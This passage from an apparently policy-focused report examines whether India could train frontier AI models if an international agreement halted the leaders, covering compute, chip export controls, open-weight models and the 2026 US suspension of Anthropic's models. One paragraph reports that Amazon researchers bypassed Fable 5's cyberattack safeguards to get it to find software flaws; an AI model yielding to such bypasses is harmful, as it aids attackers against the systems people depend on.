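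The founders replied that private investors had paid for the chips, that customers' data would stay in India, and that the income would help pay for Sarvam's own models. According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the government defended the company, saying that public support was for developing Indian models, that Sarvam's commercial services were separate, and that nobody had misused public money. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that a company with public support should answer for what it builds, but they blame the policy more than Sarvam. In their view, the government has picked a few companies to support without building the wider industry they need to support themselves with their own models.

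The founders' defence is limited but reasonable, because a Chinese model running on an Indian server sends nothing to China unless someone builds a way for it to do so. Use of the service also gives some idea of what customers want. Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and this one has 16 billion active parameters, so the daily total is up to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, Sarvam may be using as much compute every 51 days to run one Chinese model as it used to pre-train its own largest model.

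### Starting from someone else's model

If Chinese developers give away models far better than Sarvam's, an Indian team could skip pre-training and improve one of those. This would avoid the most expensive step and much of the need for rare experience. The team would also start from a strong model. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Its *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

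According to Artificial Analysis, the best open-weight model in November was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Sarvam's largest model has about a tenth as many active parameters. By downloading Kimi, an Indian team would have, within a day, a more capable model than any Sarvam has built.

Surpassing the model's original developer is harder. Prime Intellect, an American company, applied its own reinforcement learning to the base version of GLM-4.5-Air. The resulting model, INTELLECT-3, scored 22 in the April comparison, while Z.ai's own finished version scored 23. One case proves little, but it does show that a small outside team can match a Chinese laboratory's later training. Overtaking the leading companies would again require large clusters, because they now put a great deal of compute into this phase.

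Epoch AI reports that all the frontier models since 2023 have been American, with Chinese ones seven months behind on average. India would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. If China joined an agreement, it would probably forbid new releases above the limit. The row over Token Factory also suggests that a government that presented an adapted Chinese model as India's own would face the same anger on a larger scale.

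These objections are strongest while the leading developers keep advancing. If an agreement stopped them, the last open-weight models would stay four to seven months behind the frontier, nobody could recall the copies already in India, and a team there could keep working on them for years. The MIRI draft includes a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training to prevent this. A developer further training a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would reach that limit after about 160 billion tokens, or about 17 hours on 4,096 H100s. Open weights therefore do little to help India lead today, but they would make India a more serious problem for an agreement that had halted everyone else.

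### AI agents in place of researchers

Frontier developers already use AI agents to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs. If agents can do more of this work, a country might need fewer experienced people, and India's shortage would matter less.

By its own account, Sarvam used AI for some work that people used to do. It used custom models to label its training prompts, open models to discard tasks that were too easy or too hard, and Claude Opus 4 to write the reference answers for its language test. An Indian team could hand over much more of the work to current coding agents, either by paying American companies for them or running Chinese open-weight models. It couldn't yet rely on Indian models, given how badly Sarvam's did on command-line tasks.

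India has the computing power to run many agents. Sarvam handles 450 billion tokens a day, which would be enough to run 4,500 agents around the clock if each used 100 million tokens a day, mostly to reread its own earlier work.

The leaders in AI have the same agents and get better ones earlier, so agents don't help a follower catch up. Agents also need chips, both to run and for the experiments they propose. Agents that plan a hundred experiments a day are of limited use to a laboratory that can run only five, so India would gain less from them than a country with plenty of computing power.

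But an Indian team would need less skill if the leaders had stopped than if it had to catch up in a race. It would need just enough to continue their work, and better agents would keep lowering that requirement. Anyone designing an agreement would be unwise to count on India's lack of frontier researchers for more than a few years. With good agents and an open-weight model to start from, a few dozen experienced people, many of them possibly Indians returning from American companies, might already be enough to lead a project. Chips would be harder to replace than researchers.

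## Could foreign suppliers stop India by withholding chips?

The United States could halt almost all sales of advanced AI chips to India within days, and India probably won't have a factory that can make comparable chips before the mid-2030s. Chips already in India would keep working, so the harm to a training project would depend on when the cut-off came and whether the leading developers were still advancing.

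### The making of an AI chip

Nvidia's engineers design its GPUs, laying out the circuits (about 80 billion transistors in an H100) with specialised software, most of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC in Taiwan then manufactures the chips by printing the layout onto discs of silicon called wafers. For the finest layers, TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds them.

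The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the world's HBM. TSMC joins the processor and the memory in one package, and other companies, mostly Taiwanese, build the packages into servers. India's IT ministry acknowledges in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country".

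| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that could refuse | What India has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Many engineers, and a GPU planned for about 2028 |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany | Nothing comparable |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States | None |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | A factory under construction, for much older processes |
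| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | None |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States | Plants for simpler chips |

The United States appears in every row because of its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to chips made abroad with American software or tools. All of TSMC's advanced chips are made this way. In 2020 Washington used a version of the rule to make TSMC stop producing chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

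### American rules for India

India could still buy AI chips freely when the United States began restricting their export in October 2022. The restrictions covered China at first and, a year later, other countries on the Commerce Department's lists of destinations of concern. India had been off all of those lists since 2011, and the department had moved it into a group of close partners in 2018.

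The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have changed this. The Biden administration divided the world into three tiers, with 18 allies at the top and China and other arms-embargoed countries at the bottom. India was in the middle tier, where large purchases required a licence, as Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, explains. Each middle-tier country had an allowance for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the allowance came to

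790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

That many H100s, running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a little under a third of the number used to train Grok 4. The drafters set the limit so that middle-tier countries could develop any model short of the frontier. Companies that met strict security conditions could apply for more, and small orders did not count toward the limit. Without these exceptions, Yotta's order of 20,736 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would have exceeded the whole country's allowance by more than half.

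The cap never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department repealed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster to the replacement regulation.

The new regulation requires licences for advanced chips exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says the four Asian countries had served as transshipment routes (Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, 2026). India is not on the list, so an Indian company can still import Nvidia's best chips without a licence in most cases.

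The exception is that an exporter needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is only about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. IndiaAI's suppliers, which want to rent their idle GPUs to customers anywhere in the world, will have to check who those customers are. The limit does not seem to affect Sarvam's Token Factory, because Sarvam runs the Chinese models itself.

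The regulation also shows how quickly Washington could act against India. The Commerce Department filed it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, with public comments to follow. If Washington added India to the list on the same terms, American companies would be exempt, so the restriction would fall mainly on clusters that India controls. Meta and Google could keep filling their Indian data centres, while Reliance and Yotta would need licences.

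### Pax Silica and the trade deal

India's formal arrangements with the United States suggest that it will get more chips. On 20 February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply chains behind AI. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) called the move a sign that the two countries were repairing relations after a turbulent year. In its declaration, the group promises to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and Bhandari noted in March that the group had no licensing requirement yet. But he urged Washington to assure its partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted, which suggests that they have no such assurance.

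In November India and nine other countries also signed the San Francisco Declaration. It covers critical minerals, chip design and energy networks, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Business Standard's *India signs US-led Pax Silica declaration to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the signatories plan a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection.

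In a February joint statement on their trade deal, published by the Press Information Bureau (2026), India and the United States said they would significantly increase trade in GPUs and other data-centre goods. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years. The deal's framework also provides for cooperation on export controls (South Asian Herald, 2026), so India might one day have to help enforce restrictions on other countries.

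The deal is still unsigned, as IANS's *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump* (2026) noted on 3 November. Two weeks later, India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the talks were nearly finished but signing had to wait for a new American tariff framework (webindia123's *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary*, 2026). Talks were continuing on 28 November (Hindustan Times' *India continues US trade talks, eyes early 2027 rollout of EU FTA*, 2026).

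The American government currently wants to sell its chips. At the Delhi summit in February, its delegation offered partners the "American AI stack" (chips, servers, models and software) and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). ISAS (2026), a Singapore institute that studies South Asia, argues that India's engineers, data and market make it indispensable to Washington.

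India's importance as a customer probably would not protect its chip supply. Indian buyers already wait months for GPUs, so Nvidia could sell India's share to someone else. India would be harder to cut off if it made something the chip industry could not do without. Bhandari (2026) argues in *Build, Not Buy* that India should ask what the world needs rather than what applications it can build on other countries' infrastructure. Until India makes something that essential, the main protection for its chip supply is American policy, which an agreement like the MIRI draft would reverse.

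Smugglers would still get some chips into India. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even the low estimate is about 30 times the 325 H100s needed to exceed the MIRI draft's limit in 90 days. A frontier training run needs far more chips, and they must be in one place with matching network equipment, so smuggling would be a much poorer substitute for legal supply for that purpose.

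### Could India make its own?

Tata Electronics is building India's first large commercial chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat, with technology from the Taiwanese company Powerchip. The investment is ₹91,526 crore (about $10 billion) and the planned capacity is 50,000 wafers a month, according to a minister's statement in TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. When Tata began construction in 2024, the target for the first chips was the end of 2026.

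The factory will use processes from 110 down to 28 nanometres. These numbers are names for manufacturing generations, and lower numbers mean smaller transistors. TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres in 2011 and makes the H100 on a 4-nanometre-class process.

Matching the computing speed of 10,000 H100s would take about 215,000 28-nanometre chips like Google's first TPU, from 2015. That TPU performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and an H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion. Tata's factory could make that many TPUs in a day or two at full capacity, because they were small chips. But the TPU was built only for inference, and its memory was about a hundredth as fast as the H100's. India doesn't make the high-bandwidth memory needed to fix that. The work would also be spread across more than 20 times as many chips, which would be idle for much of the time while they exchanged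 results over the network.

Moving to finer processes takes years. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, went from 28 nanometres in 2015 to 7 nanometres in about 2022, with imported machines and a workforce it had been training since 2000. If Tata starts production in 2027 and improves as fast as SMIC did, it will reach 7 nanometres in about 2034. TSMC used a 7-nanometre process to make Nvidia's A100, the chip used to train GPT-4.

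The government also plans an Indian GPU. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said on 4 November 2026 that it would take about 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. That would mean late 2028. But two days later the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the roadmap was still being finalised (Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*). Neither official specified the chip's speed, memory size or manufacturing process.

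India has plenty of chip designers, though most work for foreign companies. By March 2026, start-ups supported by the government had sent 16 designs to foreign factories and received seven working chips, TelecomTalk reports. The most advanced process they used was TSMC's 12-nanometre one. The government is separately funding processors and AI accelerators based on RISC-V, a free standard for the basic instructions a chip carries out.

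Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, is a rough guide to what a good 12-nanometre GPU could do. It performs up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, an eighth of the H100's speed. Ten thousand V100s running at 40% of peak would exceed the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. Matching Grok 4's training in 90 days would take about 1.3 million V100s.

American export controls would still apply to an Indian-designed chip if TSMC manufactured it. American rules already require factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and the November regulation narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster. India can receive such chips today because it needs no licence for them. If Washington cut India off, it could stop TSMC from making the Indian GPU, as it did with Huawei's chips.

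With foreign help, an Indian GPU might be available in large numbers by about 2030, a year or two after the first working chip. It would have to be much faster than a V100 to be useful for frontier training. A chip made entirely in India is very unlikely to support frontier training before the mid-2030s, and even then India would need its own supply of HBM.

### Buying from China

Chinese accelerators are the only alternative that could support a run near the frontier before 2030. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, nearly 80% of the H100's speed. About 206,000 of them could repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days if they ran as efficiently. Huawei plans a faster chip, the Ascend 970, for the end of 2028. It is planned to perform 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice as many as the H100 and slightly fewer than the GB300s that Reliance is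 already installing.

Huawei may have few chips to spare. Bhandari says that American controls on chipmaking equipment have left Chinese companies short of chips, so they serve demand at home and give up markets such as India. India also distrusts Huawei and kept it out of its 5G networks. Bhandari expects India to make any similar decision about AI for its own reasons, whatever Washington wants. Buyers would also take a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

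Whether China joins the agreement matters more than any of this. Under a treaty led by the United States and China, like the MIRI draft, Huawei would also have to refuse to sell chips to India. If China stayed out, India could buy chips from it, but China's absence would be a much bigger problem for the agreement than India.

### The chips already in India

The chips India already has would keep working after a cut-off. Nvidia denies that its GPUs contain a remote kill switch, and installed software would keep running. Future chips could be different if governments required built-in restrictions, such as those *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests for its pause button.

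The owners would lose Nvidia's repairs, replacement parts and updates to CUDA, the software that lets programs use its GPUs. Much of the other training software is open source, so an Indian team could maintain it. Fixing faults in CUDA would be harder, and new research code would gradually stop supporting the old version. India could keep the power equipment running, since its companies are among the top ten suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear, as Bhandari notes. It would have more trouble replacing network switches and the optical parts that connect racks.

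Meta's Llama 3 run gives an upper estimate of how fast the GPUs would fail. Of its 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 and faults in their memory 72. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

The true rate is lower because a restart clears many faults. Engineers can also take parts from failed servers to repair others. Losses might rise as the equipment ages, but data-centre companies commonly plan for servers to last five or six years, and many A100s from 2020 are still working.

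The usefulness of the surviving chips would depend mostly on whether the leading AI developers kept scaling up. Suppose an Indian cluster could match the leaders' largest training run on the day of the cut-off, and then lost 9% of its chips a year. If the leaders carried on, their runs would grow fivefold a year and the cluster would quickly fall behind. If an agreement stopped them, their largest run would stay the same size, and better methods would let India do more with each remaining chip.

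| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Share of the leaders' largest run, if they continue | Multiple of the fixed target, if methods improve 1.5-fold a year | The same, if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 18% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 83% | 3% | 1.9 | 7 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6% | 2.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.02% | 4.7 | 150 |

If the leaders continued, the cluster would fall tenfold behind in less than a year and a half. After that it could produce useful models but not frontier ones. If the leaders stopped, it could stay useful for frontier work for five years or more. Methods would need to improve by only 10% a year to make up for the failed chips. The threefold rate comes from an industry with thousands of researchers and would probably slow if most of them had to stop, so the 1.5-fold column seems more realistic.

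An embargo would therefore work best against a country that had not yet received its chips. India's biggest clusters are due in 2027 and 2028, and governments usually take years to negotiate a treaty. India could see the restrictions coming and buy chips early, as Chinese companies did before several rounds of American controls. To prevent that, the United States would have to limit sales to India before there was an agreement to enforce.

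### The refused Cray

Many Indians believe that when other countries deny India a technology, they only push it to build its own. The usual example is the Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer that India wanted in the mid-1980s for scientific research and weather forecasting. The United States feared that Indian scientists would use it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, so it offered the smaller X-MP/14 instead, which went to the weather service in Delhi.

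In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune and gave it three years to build a machine that could perform a billion operations per second. C-DAC met the deadline in 1991 with the PARAM 8000, which connected many cheap processors to work on problems together. A version with 256 processors had a peak speed of a billion operations per second. The Cray that India had been refused, a design from the early 1980s, had a peak of less than half a billion. In practice the PARAM ran at 100 to 200 million, so it was probably no faster than the Cray on most real work.

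By then the leading supercomputers had become faster. Cray's C90, also from 1991, had a peak of 16 billion operations per second. In 2003 the PARAM Padma became the first of the series to enter the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers, ranking 171st. Its peak speed was about a fortieth that of the leading machine, Japan's Earth Simulator.

The refusal probably sped up India's work on parallel computers, since it gave C-DAC money, a deadline and political support. But it was not the only cause. India's National Aerospace Laboratories had a small parallel computer, the Flosolver, running in 1986, before C-DAC existed. Companies in America and Europe were also trying parallel computing, which was a cheaper way to reach high speeds than Cray's specially built processors.

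The PARAM 8000 also depended on imported processors, which were transputers from the British company Inmos. Later models used chips from Intel, Sun and IBM, and the PARAM Siddhi-AI of 2020 runs on Nvidia A100s. In more than 30 years of building supercomputers, C-DAC never had to replace the foreign processors in its main machines.

The Cray is a poor guide to a chip embargo because the United States withheld a finished machine while India could still buy the parts for another one, which C-DAC then connected. Today's frontier clusters already consist of many connected processors, and an embargo would cover the processors themselves. China has faced controls of that kind since 2022, with far more money than India and an established chip industry. Four years later, Huawei's 910C is still slower than Nvidia's H100, which launched in 2022.

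## What would India gain or lose by training its own frontier models?

The United States can withhold finished AI models as well as chips, and for 18 days in June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two of the most capable models. The order added urgency to India's debate about "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a state controls at home. Some Indians who call for sovereign AI want a frontier model trained in India. Others would settle for any good model that a foreign government couldn't cut off. That fallback would cost far less than training a frontier model and would meet most of the needs Indians cite.

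### The shutdown of June 2026

Indian companies had worried about access since 7 April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. Because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. ThePrint reported that the named partners included no Indian company. Within ten days, three Indian payment companies (Paytm's owner One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs) were pressing for access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026).

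Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June that government agencies and private firms had gained access to Mythos. The government's access was probably limited at best, because a month later S. Krishnan of the IT ministry still spoke of exploring India's participation.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those living in America and Anthropic's foreign staff. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way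 to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone but kept its older models available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of American companies and agencies, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day.

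Mythos 5 remained closed to India. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, wrote that Washington had kept its export restrictions on that version. Anthropic says the restrictions had ended but that it was still working with the US government on readmitting foreign partners. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reported that IT ministry sources said in early November, almost seven months after the first version appeared, that the national cybersecurity agency had obtained access to Mythos and would start using it slowly.

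### What it cost Indian firms

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, with 5.8% of all use of Claude.ai, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*. The suspension still did little direct damage, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Nobody had built much on it, and customers could go back to the model they had used the week before.

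The bigger effect was on trust. One day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest software exporter, had announced a plan to train 50,000 employees on Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described the deal as in limbo. Indian companies also began evaluating Chinese open-weight models that they could run themselves. Gupta notes that companies that switch may not return soon, because moving back would require new tests, retraining and regulatory certification.

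Anthropic still kept expanding in India. In August it hired a head of applied AI for the country, its third senior appointment there in seven months, according to Lakshmi T's *Explained* (2026). In December it announced an Indian lab whose first projects could include government portals, Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026).

Lakshmi T adds that Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India. That would have made no difference in June, because the order was based on the user's nationality, regardless of where the servers were.

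### Washington's assurances

Krishnan met Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, in Washington on 24 June. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, Krishnan told reporters the next day that the Americans had said access to technology, once provided, would not be cut off. By then, Indian users had been without Fable 5 for almost two weeks.

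Helberg himself was more guarded in public. The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout* quotes him describing a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models to India and other trusted partners. Neither man cited a written commitment.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control agency, told Congress that the June order had not needed a review by other agencies (S&P Global), so the department can quickly issue another on its own. The risk of losing access also extends to other companies' models, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request in the same month.

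Two of the experts Gupta interviewed want India to negotiate firmer terms of access. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, would ask for the same treatment as allies, or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners built on Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra of the consultancy AI&Beyond wants fixed tiers of eligibility, so that access does not become a bargaining chip. A treaty commitment would cost India almost nothing compared with a frontier training programme, but it would depend on later American governments keeping their word.

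### Secure access and cyber defence

Companies that fear another shutdown can already fall back on open-weight models, because the US government cannot switch off a copy on an Indian server. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which is tolerable for a bank's customer service or a hospital's records. Krishnan himself recommends having three or four reliable suppliers of each such technology, which supports spreading purchases more than making everything in India.

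Cyber defence is a stronger reason to train a frontier model, because a defender has to find a flaw before an attacker with the best available model does. Kazim Rizvi, who founded the think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a system like Mythos could within hours find mediocre flaws across Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and the network through which Indians share their financial records. It would not need one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that TCS and Infosys were testing their software against this threat in May, and that Infosys wanted to prepare patches for Finacle, its widely used banking system.

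While it waited for Mythos, the IT ministry tested critical code with other models, which Krishnan estimated had 60% to 70% of Mythos's capability. He did not name them, but they were probably foreign, given how Sarvam's models score on coding tests. The ministry's "in-house" capability may therefore be Indian staff using foreign models.

An Indian frontier model would close the remaining gap only if India kept it near the frontier year after year. Until the mid-2030s India would also need imported chips, and the US government can block most of them. India would therefore still be vulnerable to an American cutoff, though losing chip imports would affect it more slowly than losing access to American models.

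An agreement that halted the leaders would further weaken the case for India training its own frontier models, because the open-weight models it could use instead would stop falling behind. The case would grow stronger if members also refused to share their existing models with countries outside the agreement. The June order showed that the United States can restrict access quickly, though clumsily.

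### Rivalry with China and Pakistan

Indian troops fought Chinese troops in the Himalayas in 2020, and India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025. China is Pakistan's main arms supplier, so Indian planners have to consider that India could face Chinese military AI on both borders.

Most battlefield uses do not require a frontier model. Software that recognises vehicles in drone images or translates intercepted speech has to be small enough to run on equipment in the field and has to work without an internet connection, which rules out a model hosted on a foreign company's servers. Business Standard reports that India's defence sector is already developing language models for "air-gapped" systems, which have no link to outside networks. For these systems, Indian control matters more than being a few months closer to the most capable models.

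Cyber operations and weapons research are different, because the side with the more capable model may win. According to Sobhan, CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If India's leaders came to agree with him, they would worry much less about cost.

Indian officials could also doubt that an American supplier would let the country's armed forces use its models for war. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) recounts that Anthropic sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance even when the customer was the Pentagon. India's armed forces could hardly expect looser terms. This is probably the best argument for an Indian frontier model, but it doesn't prove that India needs one. With an open-weight model, no supplier can refuse a request, and the defence work that officials have described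 uses much smaller systems.

### Software jobs

India's IT-services companies sell their engineers' time, mainly to American and European clients. AI threatens that business by doing some of the engineers' work. The Next Web reports that in June the American property company Opendoor closed its Indian office, which had about 250 employees, and cited teams built around AI as the reason. An Indian frontier model would threaten such jobs too, though more of the profit would stay in India.

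The industry's own requests are more modest. Nasscom wants a three-year government scheme to help companies develop AI services and retrain their staff, according to Free Press Journal's *Nasscom Proposes 3-Year Government-Backed AI Scheme To Accelerate India's Tech Industry Growth*.

The June order did reveal a more specific danger. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, an American consultancy could have kept Fable 5 for its American staff while Indian engineers on a rival bid went without it. Vijay Rayapati, chief executive of the software company Atomicwork, raised a similar worry about firms with teams in several countries. Indian outsourcing companies could not compete for long with American rivals whose models were a generation ahead.

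A domestic model would protect them only if it was nearly as good as the one they had lost and American clients allowed it into their systems. Guaranteed access to the models clients already use would be much more useful.

### Languages and prestige

Indian languages are a good reason to train Indian models but not frontier ones, because Sarvam already does well in them with a fraction of the compute used for frontier models. The commercial argument for local models is mostly about price. Hemant Mohapatra of the investment firm Lightspeed, which has backed both Sarvam and Anthropic, says India cannot simply copy foreign solutions and has to build and serve its models locally, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026).

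Foreign developers are improving too. Anthropic has collected better training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi and Malayalam, and is working with Indian non-profit organisations on tests in farming and law. If it succeeds, Indian developers' advantage in quality will shrink, so they will have to compete on cost and control.

The prestige India would gain from a frontier model is harder to estimate. In 2023 India became the first country to land a spacecraft near the Moon's south pole, for about $75 million. A training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about seven times as much on rented chips, not counting experiments. A record-setting model is also usually surpassed within months, whereas India's landing will always be the first.

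The Indian government could win public approval at home for less than the cost of training a frontier model. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model will be the largest that any Indian company has trained, and few voters will compare it with the newest American one.

### Rent from foreign developers

India can earn money from foreign AI companies without training anything. At a rent of about $100 per kilowatt a month, a gigawatt data centre whose tenants bring their own chips would earn

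1,000,000 kW × $100 × 12 = $1.2 billion a year

That is good business for a landlord such as Reliance, but it equals only 0.4% of the IT industry's yearly revenue. India would also gain construction work, power stations and some tax revenue.

This income depends on American tenants. An Indian frontier project would do it little harm in normal times. But if India ran one in defiance of an agreement the United States had joined, Google, Meta and Microsoft might have to stop expanding there, and the landlords would lobby hard against the project. If the agreement were loose and left India free to host other countries' training runs, the same landlords would favor staying outside it because they would profit from the hosting.

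### The proposed ₹20,000 crore fund

In September 2026 the Economic Times reported a proposal for a ₹20,000 crore fund for frontier AI and computing, which the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) calls the National Frontier AI and Compute Fund. It would be the closest India has come to a state budget for a frontier model. In 2025 Outlook Business' *Explained* discussed doubling the existing AI Mission to the same amount.

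The fund still seems to be only a proposal. Business Standard's 9 November report on the government's plans for domestic models lists the IndiaAI Mission's ₹10,372 crore as their funding and mentions no new fund. The next obvious opportunity to create one is the national budget in February 2027.

At about ₹96 to the dollar, the fund would be worth $2.1 billion. The table sets that beside other sums.

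| Sum | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, 2026-27 | $0.1 billion | Budgeted |
| IndiaAI Mission, five years | $1.1 billion | Approved in 2024, mostly unspent |
| Proposed frontier fund | $2.1 billion | Proposal |
| Mohandas Pai's sovereign AI fund, each year | $5.2 billion | One investor's suggestion |
| Second semiconductor fund | $13.4 billion | Launched in August 2026 |
| Reliance's investment, year to March 2026 | $15.2 billion | Spent |
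| Meta's capital spending, 2025 | About $72 billion | Spent |

The fund equals about seven weeks of Reliance's investment or 11 days of Meta's. If India spent all of it on renting chips, and the final training run took the usual 10% to 23% of that spending, the run would get $200 million to $480 million. A run the size of the one for Grok 4, a model from July 2025, costs about $530 million, so even the top of that range would fall a little short.

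It could come close if one experienced team had all the money and newer, cheaper chips. Indian politics makes that unlikely. Jagran reports that KBS Sidhu, a retired senior civil servant, has already asked for a fair share for Punjab, to spend on farming, water management and models in Punjabi. These may well be better uses of public money, but a fund that gave every state and language a share would not have enough left for a frontier run.

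Government funding can also fall short of the amount announced. In 2025-26 the government budgeted ₹20,000 crore for a scheme to support private research and development, then cut its estimate to ₹3,000 crore, according to the Takshashila Institution. It has budgeted ₹20,000 crore again for 2026-27.

The semiconductor fund, which is more than six times the size of the proposed AI fund, shows that India will pay for technological independence when it expects factories and jobs to result.

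### Who would pay for the model?

A frontier developer needs paying customers as well as an initial grant, because each new model costs more than the last. OpenAI charges less than $5 a month for a subscription in India, 凤凰网 reports. Ten million people paying $5 a month would bring in $600 million a year, barely more than the chip rental for one training run the size of Grok 4's. That revenue would also have to cover experiments, salaries and the computers that answer users' requests. An Indian developer would also have to charge for a service that Google gives Jio's customers for free.

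Indian developers could sell abroad, but they would compete with American companies at the top of the market and free Chinese models at the bottom. Private investors seem to see the same difficulty. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) reports that the US invested about fifty times as much as India.

Weak demand would not stop a government that regarded the model as a weapon or an insurance policy, but it would mean the state had to keep paying, probably for as long as frontier models kept improving.

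### "The application capital of the world"

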